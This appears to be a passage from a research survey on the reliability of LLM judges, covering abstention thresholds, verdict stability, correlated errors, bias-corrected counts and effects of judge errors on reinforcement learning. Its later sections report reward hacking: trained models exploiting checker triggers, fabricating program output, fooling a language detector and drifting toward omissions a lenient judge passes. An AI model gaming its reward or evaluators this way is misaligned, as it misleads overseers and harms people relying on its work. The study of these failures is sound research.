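Neither accuracy figure is enough alone. Accuracy on all items is the same for the first two judges, even though a reviewer could correct ten errors by checking the second judge's abstentions. Accuracy on answered items leaves out the ten cases that still need a decision, and a judge could raise it to 100% by answering only a few easy items.

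Human reviewers' abstentions can also be left out of the results. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), physicians reviewed 72 responses to estimate how many unsafe answers an LLM judge catches. The researchers excluded the six responses marked "cannot judge", which left 66. If the judge also struggled with the excluded responses, the estimate would be too high.

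### Setting a confidence threshold

A judge that never abstains can still defer if a program accepts its confident verdicts and sends the rest elsewhere. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. For a threshold λ and a tolerated error rate α, they require

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

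The method needs a calibration set, a sample of items with human verdicts. The program starts with a very high threshold and counts the judge's errors among the accepted items. It then calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, because a small sample may contain few errors by chance. It lowers the threshold step by step while that limit stays below α.

The limit makes strict targets hard to meet. At 95% confidence, five errors among 100 accepted verdicts give an upper limit of about 10.2% on the error rate, which narrowly misses a 10% target. Meeting a 5% target requires at least 59 accepted verdicts, even if none is wrong.

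Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of chatbot answers, with 500 calibration items. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the pairs when it judged them all. With a target of 85% agreement, the method judged 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of repeated trials, as designed. It started with cheap models and passed doubtful pairs to stronger models, but not to people. The pairs it left undecided were also harder for people, whose average agreement was 82% on those pairs and 90% on the rest.

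Coverage depends on how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence did this barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. Jung and colleagues raised the AUC to 0.72 by giving the judge examples of different people's choices and measuring how far its answers agreed across those examples.

A bias can also make a judge confidently wrong. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) addressed the preference for whichever text comes first by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If the judge prefers a different text when the order changes, the average moves toward 50% and the program is more likely to abstain. They left ties out of the test, although judges in the Essen audit rarely called a tie even when experts did. The correction also wouldn't help with a bias that is the same in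 both orders, such as a preference for longer texts.

### Retrieval before abstention

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) applied thresholds to factual questions. When the judge is unsure, the program searches the web and asks it again, abstaining only if it is still unsure. For Qwen3-8B judging its own answers to one set of questions, this raised coverage from 7% to 82% with a 20% error target. With a 5% target, coverage on the two hardest sets was close to zero. The researchers envisage human review of the remaining cases but didn't include it in the study.

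The measured error rate stayed within the target in every combination tested. However, in the main experiment another model assigned the "true" labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the guarantee concerns agreement with that model. The proof also applies only to thresholds fixed in advance, but the program uses the calibration data to pick the best of many threshold pairs. A stricter version corrects for this search.

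### What a guarantee would miss in subtle errors

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration items. Jung and colleagues found that theirs still held when different chatbots wrote the answers. Moving from planted errors to real text could be a bigger change. For example, when Fox and colleagues applied their evolved prompt to commercial scribes' output, it flagged far more of the apparently sound notes.

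The guarantees also limit only the average error rate, which can hide failures on rare errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clinical notes lack an important fact and a judge confidently passes all 1,000. Only 5% of its verdicts are wrong, so it meets a 10% target with full coverage while catching none of the omissions. A hospital would need a separate target for the share of flawed notes that the judge either flags or sends to a clinician.

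*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the study of incomplete chatbot answers that Fox and colleagues cite, comes close to such a test. Clinicians who used the judge's scores to choose which answers to read would have to review more than 90% of them to find 90% of the incomplete ones. Choosing at random would work about as well, because a random 90% of the answers contains, on average, 90% of the incomplete ones.

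The reason is that the judges poorly separated complete answers from incomplete ones, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.66 across the models and prompts. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases. A clinician given the judge's explanation would therefore often still have to look for the missing fact.

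## Repeated measurement: whether a judge errs the same way each time

A judge that makes mistakes can still give a useful count of flawed texts if it makes them at a known and steady rate. But "steady" can mean four different things:

- Run stability: the judge gives the same verdict when it reads the same prompt again.
- Prompt stability: the verdict survives a change in the wording, the language or the order of the texts.
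- Version stability: a larger or newer model makes the same errors as the one it replaces.
- Text stability: error rates measured on one collection of texts hold on another.

Run stability is the easiest to measure because it needs no human labels, but it doesn't imply any of the others. A judge that always picked the first of two answers would give the same verdict on every run, but reverse it if someone swapped the answers.

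### The same prompt, run again

The most reassuring study is *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026). It had 12 models classify 534 items, most of them chatbot answers that were either acceptable or not. Each model judged every item five times with each of three prompts, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, set to 0. The five runs agreed at least 95.5% of the time for every combination of model and prompt.

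This figure does not measure whether the verdicts were right, and it is weak evidence of whether they stay the same when the prompt changes. Agreement between runs was nearly the same for all three prompts, but two prompts can each produce consistent verdicts from run to run and still disagree with each other.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan found much less stability. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of runs that depart from the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions accounted for most of the flips. Eight questions for each judge had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, and a rate above 50% was possible because the judge could also call a tie.

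GPT-4o-mini took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap. Temperature explains a good part of it, since GPT-4o-mini's flip rate fell to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's to 7.9% at temperature 0. The items also differed. Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of nearly equal quality, which the judges scored 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so many comparisons had no clear winner. Biskupski and Kleber kept only the models and prompts that had done best on their items, and the best combination reached an F1 of 0.96, so most of those items were easy for the judges.

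Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the flip rate reflects both instability between runs and the effect of answer order. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remained at temperature 0 to small computational differences in OpenAI's service. The description implies that the shuffling continued in that test. If it did, an order effect is at least as likely to explain why a judge still flipped half the time on one question.

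### How many runs are enough

A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 questions with high flip rates, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 runs were not enough to reach 95%.

More runs are needed when a judge's verdicts on a question are nearly evenly split. Under the binomial distribution, if a judge gives one verdict 90% of the time, the majority of three independent runs will match that verdict 97% of the time. If it gives the verdict only 60% of the time, the majority will match it about 75% of the time with 11 runs and about 93% of the time with 51.

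Yagubyan describes the flips as incorrect outcomes, but the reference here is the judge's own majority, not a human label.

The majority verdict can also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict over 20 runs per prompt changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because some of the questions were close. The language of the texts may also matter. Some of the models that Zhang and Beheshti tested on clinical notes leaned toward "error" in one language and "no error" in another.

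### Consistent judges that are wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three public benchmarks at temperature 0 and collected about 541,000 verdicts. For 16 of the judges, they measured test–retest reliability (a judge's agreement with itself across runs) and position bias. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and calculated how far the share of wins for the answer shown first was from one half.

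Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1, but also the largest position bias, 0.192. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer, its verdicts matched the reference only 64.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

Norman and colleagues call this a consistency–bias paradox, though it follows directly from what the two measures count. Only these two of the 16 judges had a reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as repeatable (0.977) but had a bias of only 0.038. A judge with high run stability can have a large or small bias, so measuring stability can't replace measuring bias.

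### The same judge on other texts

A bias measured on one collection may not carry over to another. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and four other judges on pairs of identical answers, where the right verdict was a tie. Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five. Norman and colleagues found a bias of 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would be about 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties, because that scale subtracts the second answer's share of wins from the first's. The results may differ because a judge can easily recognise two identical answers as a tie, but relies on position when two different answers are hard to rank.

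The results for length differ even more. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict for any of their judges. Soumik used pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long but no better. Among the models in both studies, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer more often by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter one more often by 12 points. A correlation across ordinary answers, which differ in many ways besides length, can easily miss a preference that appears when length is almost the only difference.

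Accuracy changed with the texts too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where human preferences are the reference, but 20th on JudgeBench. The judges' scores on MT-Bench were so close together that small differences produced large changes in rank. But Llama's verdicts were also less stable on JudgeBench, where swapping the answers changed 25.3% of them, compared with 7.7% on MT-Bench. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, swapping changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

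### Replacing the judge with a larger or newer one

When organisations replace a judge with a better model, a change in the results may come from the judge instead of the texts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared two kinds of upgrade on four datasets. The first moved to larger Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the second moved through four successive releases of MiniMax M2.

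Increasing model size brought a clear gain only from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially appealing, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 67.8% there but did slightly worse than the smallest model on two other datasets. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it, and on the datasets of paired answers the differences were at most 2.2 percentage points.

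Larger models also had smaller biases, but the biases didn't disappear. Reversing the order changed 32% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts on LLMBar and 14.7% of the latest MiniMax release's.

Two versions with equal accuracy may not be interchangeable. If two judges are each right on 85% of texts but wrong on different ones, they disagree on 30%. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini had almost the same flip rate, yet their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions.

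Upgrading the judge can also seem to make almost no difference on one benchmark and a clear difference on another. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 matched the reference 83.2%, 83.0% and 83.6% of the time on MT-Bench, leaving out ties. On JudgeBench, the same three models scored 66.7%, 75.1% and 81.2%.

Providers can also change a hosted model without renaming it. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and didn't measure the effect of such changes. Even a fixed model can behave differently on new software, as Mohammadi found when a rerun after two months produced much lower flag rates.

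### Why repeated votes add little

Asking a judge several times helps only if the runs make different mistakes. The effective number of votes measures how far they do:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n votes have an average correlation of ρ, the average of those votes is as variable as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. This effective number of votes is n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. For values of ρ in between, it never exceeds 1/ρ, however many votes are added.

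Yang and colleagues had the same judge vote repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen models, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones. For the MiniMax models it was 0.664 to 0.706, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.3. Each model was therefore right nearly every time on some pairs and wrong nearly every time on others.

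In the paper's own example, the smallest Qwen model scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This small gain doesn't show that correlated errors limited the benefit of voting. Independent votes would have lowered accuracy to about 43% with five, because the judge was right less than half the time on a yes-or-no question. The full set of juries that Yang and colleagues formed by repeating one judge provides better evidence of correlation. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes missed the juries' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for correlation.

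Asking a model to review its own verdict works no better. Biskupski and Kleber gave six models their earlier verdicts and explanations and asked them to correct any mistakes. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

### Errors that different models share

Using different models should help more, because their training data and developers differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their answers on 1,000 items were compared with the majority label from 100 people per item.

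The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time.

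Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. Kohli drew a third of the items from those that people disagreed on most, where the majority label is only the most popular answer. The best judge is also easy to identify once the labels are known, but someone without them might choose a worse one.

The newest evidence suggests that stronger judges share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench:

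| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All of these | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models in the third row come from different companies, yet any two of them were both wrong about 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. If each is wrong on 8% of pairs, two independent judges would both be wrong on 0.64% of pairs, and 7.7 times that is about 5%. So when one model is wrong, each of the others is also wrong roughly 60% of the time.

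Mislabelled pairs could account for part of this overlap. If 4% of the labels were wrong and all three judges judged those pairs correctly, the bad labels alone would cause half of each judge's apparent errors to be shared. Hossain and colleagues found that random label noise hardly changed the correlation among their small open models, but those models were wrong about a third of the time, so a few bad labels would affect their correlation much less.

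The results also show that the number of effective votes doesn't predict accuracy. The panel that combined the small models with the stronger ones gave the most independent information, but on RewardBench the majority vote of the three leading models alone was more accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

A panel of judges can outperform its best member even when the judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. Ghafouri tested six judges of clinical agents, and their majority vote was also slightly better than the best individual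 judge.

The greater danger is treating every vote as separate evidence. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and tested whether ten judges' votes favoured the preferred ones. When they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, the preference was statistically significant in 79% of samples from one category of questions, compared with 52% when they counted each pair once. The preferred answers were better according to the reference, so the extra positive results weren't false, but the votes didn't provide enough evidence for them.

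### Correcting a total for a known bias

If a judge's error rates are known, a simple formula removes their effect on a total. Suppose a share θ of texts is flawed, and the judge has a detection rate H and a false-alarm rate F. The share it flags overall is

q = Hθ + F(1 − θ) = F + (H − F)θ

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − F) / (H − F)

The true error share is the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen correction.

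Fox and colleagues' pipeline for finding missing facts in clinical notes caught 24.6% of omissions with a 2.7% false-alarm rate. If it flagged 49 of 1,000 new notes (4.9%), the estimated share with an omission would be (4.9 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7), or about 10%.

The formula divides by the flag-rate difference, H − F, so it works badly for judges whose two flag rates are close. It multiplies any sampling error in the flagged share by 1/(H − F). This factor is about 4.6 for the pipeline and about 56 for the best scored design that Fox and colleagues tested, which flagged 8.3% of notes with omissions and 6.5% of clean ones.

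The table applies the formula to judges from several studies. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a sample of 1,000 texts, 10% of them flawed, assuming both rates are known exactly.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error multiplied by | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi's step-checking judge, wrong-tool faults | 100% | 0% | 1 | ±2 |
| Judge of answers to surgical patients | 90.2% | 5.4% | 1.2 | ±3 |
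| Pipeline for omissions | 24.6% | 2.7% | 4.6 | ±6 |
| Best scored design for omissions | 8.3% | 6.5% | 56 | ±86 |
| Mohammadi's reply-only judge, wrong-tool faults | 34% | 33% | about 100 | about ±290 |

With the scored design, an estimate of 10% would be compatible with almost any true share. Matching the pipeline's margin of error would take roughly 200,000 notes instead of 1,000. Even this number is optimistic, because the gap between 8.3% and 6.5% is within noise, and the formula gives no estimate if the true gap is zero.

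A stable bias is therefore useless unless the judge also flags faulty runs more often than sound ones. Mohammadi's 8-billion-parameter judge had a very steady bias, but it flagged nearly every run, so the number it flags is about the same whether few runs are faulty or many.

### What the correction cannot do

The error rates have to be accurate, which requires a lot of labelled texts. The pipeline's 2.7% false-alarm rate comes from only three flagged notes out of 112. If the true rate were 1%, the same 49 flags would imply that 17% of the notes had an omission, but if it were 5%, almost none would have one.

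The benchmark rates also have to hold on the new texts. The pipeline's false alarms rose sharply on 261 notes from commercial scribes, of which it flagged 84, or 32%. With the benchmark rates, the formula would estimate that 135% of these notes had an omission, which is impossible. A smaller shift in the rates would be harder to notice because the wrong estimate would look plausible.

Finally, the formula corrects only the total. In the example of 1,000 notes, 100 have an omission, and the pipeline's 49 flags include about 25 of these and 24 sound notes. Knowing that the total should be 100 doesn't show which flags are mistaken or where the other 75 omissions are. It also doesn't correct the individual verdicts that serve as rewards when a judge is used to train another model.

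### Bounds instead of exact error rates

In practice, researchers have a small set of texts with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. How much the large set helps depends on how well they know the judge's error rates. Shen and colleagues derive both extremes for large samples. Let V be the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone, k the number of texts with only a judge's verdict for each human-labelled text, and r the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Then

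variance with known error rates = V / (1 + kr²)

variance with estimated error rates = V × (1 − r²k / (k + 1))

For the pipeline, r² is about 0.09 when 10% of notes are flawed. With 100 judged notes for every human-labelled one, the variance would fall by about 90% if the judge's error rates were known, but by only 9% if they were estimated from the same human labels. For the best scored design, r² is about 0.0005, and the variance would fall by about 4% with known rates and 0.05% with estimated ones.

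Shen and colleagues propose a method between these extremes. It estimates the share of flawed texts and the judge's two rates together, but keeps each rate within bounds. These bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the human-labelled texts, so a smaller sample gives wider bounds.

On both toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the method reduced the mean squared error of the estimated share by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without bounds. Setting separate bounds for texts according to the judge's confidence increased the reduction to about 23% on the comments and 30% on the replies, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of human labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 40% more.

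The gain carries a risk of lasting bias. If the bounds exclude the true rates, collecting more verdicts from the judge makes the estimate more precise but no closer to the truth. Shen and colleagues show that when the rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in the detection rate, where θ is the share of texts that are flawed. When 5% of texts are flawed, this factor is 19, so a study with few human labels should use most of them on texts that are probably sound.

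## Training experiments: what a judge's errors do to the model it trains

A hospital that uses a judge to count flawed notes can correct the total for the judge's known error rates. Training has no such total to correct, because each verdict changes the model a little, and the changed model writes the next notes the judge assesses.

### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer to a prompt, the answer receives a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An LLM judge that supplies the reward might give 1 for "no error" and 0 for "error".

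Many recent methods compare several answers to the same prompt. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the program samples a group of answers and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes four notes from one consultation and the judge passes only the first. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the first note has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others have about −0.6 each. If the judge passed the first note because it missed an error, training makes that error more likely. If the judge gives all four notes the same verdict, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

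*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to train an 8-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and reach a diagnosis. After each turn, an evaluator scores the model's reply on eight dimensions, including safety, medical accuracy, completeness and empathy. The reward is normally a weighted sum of these scores. But if the safety score falls below a threshold, the reward is −1 regardless of the other scores, and a very low score for reasoning or accuracy makes it −0.75. At the end, the model earns 1, 0.5 or 0 for its diagnosis.

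These overrides prevent a dangerous reply from getting a good average score, provided that the evaluator detects the danger. Completeness has no override, so a reply that leaves out an important question or warning loses only part of the weighted sum, unless the evaluator also marks it as unsafe.

### Errors that only slow learning

Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a flawed one. Suppose the judge passes a flawed answer with probability a and fails a correct one with probability b. Researchers who study training call a the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate, because they treat a pass as the positive verdict. In error detection, a is the share of errors the judge misses and b is its false-alarm rate.

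A correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a flawed one earns a. A single formula covers both:

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b)r

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If a share m of the group is correct, the expected mean is a + (1 − a − b)m, and the subtraction leaves

(1 − a − b)(r − m)

The constant term a has dropped out, leaving the factor 1 − a − b, which is the judge's flag-rate difference. As long as a + b is below 1, correct answers still receive more reward than flawed ones, so the model learns in the right direction but more slowly. If a + b equals 1, the verdicts carry no information, and above 1 training favours flawed answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal again, but not its direction.

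Experiments with random errors largely agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. This left a flag-rate difference of only 0.2, but the model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. The model learned nothing when half of the rewards were flipped.

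The formula predicts the direction of learning better than the final result. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of its rewards, although the factor was still positive, at 0.4. Training also has a limited budget, and many methods penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. In El Mansouri and colleagues' study, also in the synthesis, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

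### A stable bias that rewards omission

The derivation assumes that the judge misses every kind of error equally often, but real judges miss some kinds more often than others. They are particularly weak at noticing facts missing from clinical notes. A hypothetical judge might pass 90% of correct notes, 88% of notes with an omission and 50% of notes with a false statement.

One model always records a doubtful fact and gets it wrong in one note in ten. Its average reward is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. Another model always leaves the fact out and earns 0.88. Training therefore favours leaving the fact out, even though doing so never produces a correct note.

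Leaving the fact out pays whenever

chance of getting the fact wrong > flag-rate difference for omissions / flag-rate difference for false statements

For this judge, the right-hand side is 0.02/0.40, or 5%. For the single-call yes-or-no judge that Fox and colleagues told to check completeness, it would be about 13%, based on the measured differences.

A model that always got the fact right would earn 0.90, more than either of these. The danger is therefore in facts that are hard to get right and easy to leave out. Once the model stops recording such a fact, no note in a group contains it, so training has no better note to reinforce.

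A perfectly stable bias produces this effect most reliably, because every batch of notes pushes the model in the same direction. If the judge's leniency toward omissions changed from one batch to the next, the effects would partly cancel out. The bias would be harmless only if it applied equally to every note, as the constant a does.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. It defines reward hacking as training that raises the bias instead of the quality.

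### Errors built into an arithmetic checker

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how different errors affect training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which the true reward is always known. A program, not an LLM judge, compared the model's final answer with the right one. The researchers added one kind of error at a time and trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 256 answers per step and four to each sum.

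| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Passes half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Fails half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
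| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

*True accuracy on 500 new sums after training. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.*

In a delay, accuracy eventually comes close to what a perfect checker would have produced. OLMo still ended 13.5 points short of that when the checker marked half of its correct answers wrong, so "delay" does not describe that run well. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls. When the checker accepted approximate answers, it passed nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all the answers in a group then had the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

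The two trigger words had very different effects because the model associated them with different ways of answering. When it used "Certainly" to earn the reward, it opened with the word and then usually worked through the sum correctly. When it used "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output. For the sum above, the made-up output led it to answer −33.054 instead of 79.637.

A checker with a lower error rate did not always train a better model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the checker accepted, so that it passed only answers on one side of the right one. This checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

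### Predicting which errors do harm

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

They calculate the true advantage with a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than other answers to the same sum, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then chose about 60 three-word phrases and trained a separate model with each as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

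| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding phrases associated with correct answers led to a plateau, while rewarding those associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if the phrases were common at the start, but had little effect if they were rarer. A model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum.

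By this measure, omissions that a judge overlooks could be dangerous. A note that lacks an important fact counts as flawed, so its true advantage is never positive, and omissions are already common in the notes that models write. A collapse would also be harder to notice, because the notes would stay fluent and mostly accurate while fewer of them were complete. This extrapolates from arithmetic tasks, where the trigger guaranteed the full reward. A judge that passes only some omissions would push the model toward them less strongly.

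Another test made the checker's error less consistent. When the checker rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker. This supports the idea that consistent errors are more dangerous than intermittent ones, but the intermittent checker also made fewer errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

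The main results held across three random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they come from a single arithmetic task and errors the researchers wrote by hand.

### Errors that models did not exploit

A model can exploit an error only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so it was unharmed by the error that ruined the other models. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that passed any answer whose length fell within a certain range. In most settings this only delayed learning, because the models rarely managed to produce answers of the right length. The effect was worse for lengths around 300, which their answers tended towards anyway.

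The models also learned to avoid wrong rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repeated English words that caused the program identifying the language to make mistakes. Both then learned to do the sums, though later than usual.

Gupta and Joshi report similar variation. Researchers planted eight biases in a judge that marks against a rubric. Models exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. In a programming experiment by Zhang, tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The wrong passes did not become more common over 800 steps.

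An error can do damage even if the model being trained cannot exploit it. Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in a mathematics answer key with wrong answers that the model had produced. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it trains could have a similar effect.

### LLM judges as the source of the reward

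Errors in LLM judges are harder to study because nobody has chosen them in advance. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,000 answers to reasoning problems, half of them correct, to measure how well judges recognise correct answers when the prompt contains a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. These figures match the benchmark scores of two small judges, Qwen3-1.7B (81.1%) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%).

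On a balanced set, accuracy is 0.5 plus half the flag-rate difference, so a judge with 81% accuracy has a flag-rate difference of 0.62, about three times the 0.2 at which the model in Lv and colleagues' experiment still learned well. A judge with random errors at that rate should have trained the model successfully, so this judge's errors were probably of a kind that training amplifies, or its accuracy fell as the model's answers changed. This comparison is only suggestive because it spans different models and training methods.

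A judge's accuracy also depends on which answers it grades. Yan and colleagues built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had disagreed. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.2% on the ordinary set and 72.6% on the hard one. A judge that marked every answer wrong would have scored 70.9% on the hard set. Training may steer a model toward hard answers like these, because the wrong answers that a judge mistakenly passes are the plausible ones.

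Some models have learned much cruder ways to earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. Li and colleagues saw five of ten mathematics runs collapse, mostly into empty answers. A developer who reads a few outputs will notice failures like these, but a missing fact in a fluent note is much easier to overlook.

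### Training with medical rubrics

The closest evidence on clinical text comes from models trained with medical rubrics, where a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion and the reward combines these verdicts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge with a strong one. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak judge's error rates on the medical rubrics were 10.3% for wrong passes and 6.8% for wrong failures, measured against a panel of leading models. During training, the share of the weak judge's newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so the model's apparent gains came increasingly from the judge's mistakes.

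The strong judge showed no such trend, but training with it still lowered overall answer quality, by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale compared with 2.26 under the weak judge. When leading models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The rubric left out some ways an answer can be bad, and even a judge that applies it perfectly cannot make up for that.

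*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical consultations. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs, and a judge from another family preferred it in nearly all. The paper also compared two judges' verdicts on criteria from physicians. Before training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the answer but DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on about a quarter of the criteria. After training, they disagreed in this way on nearly half.

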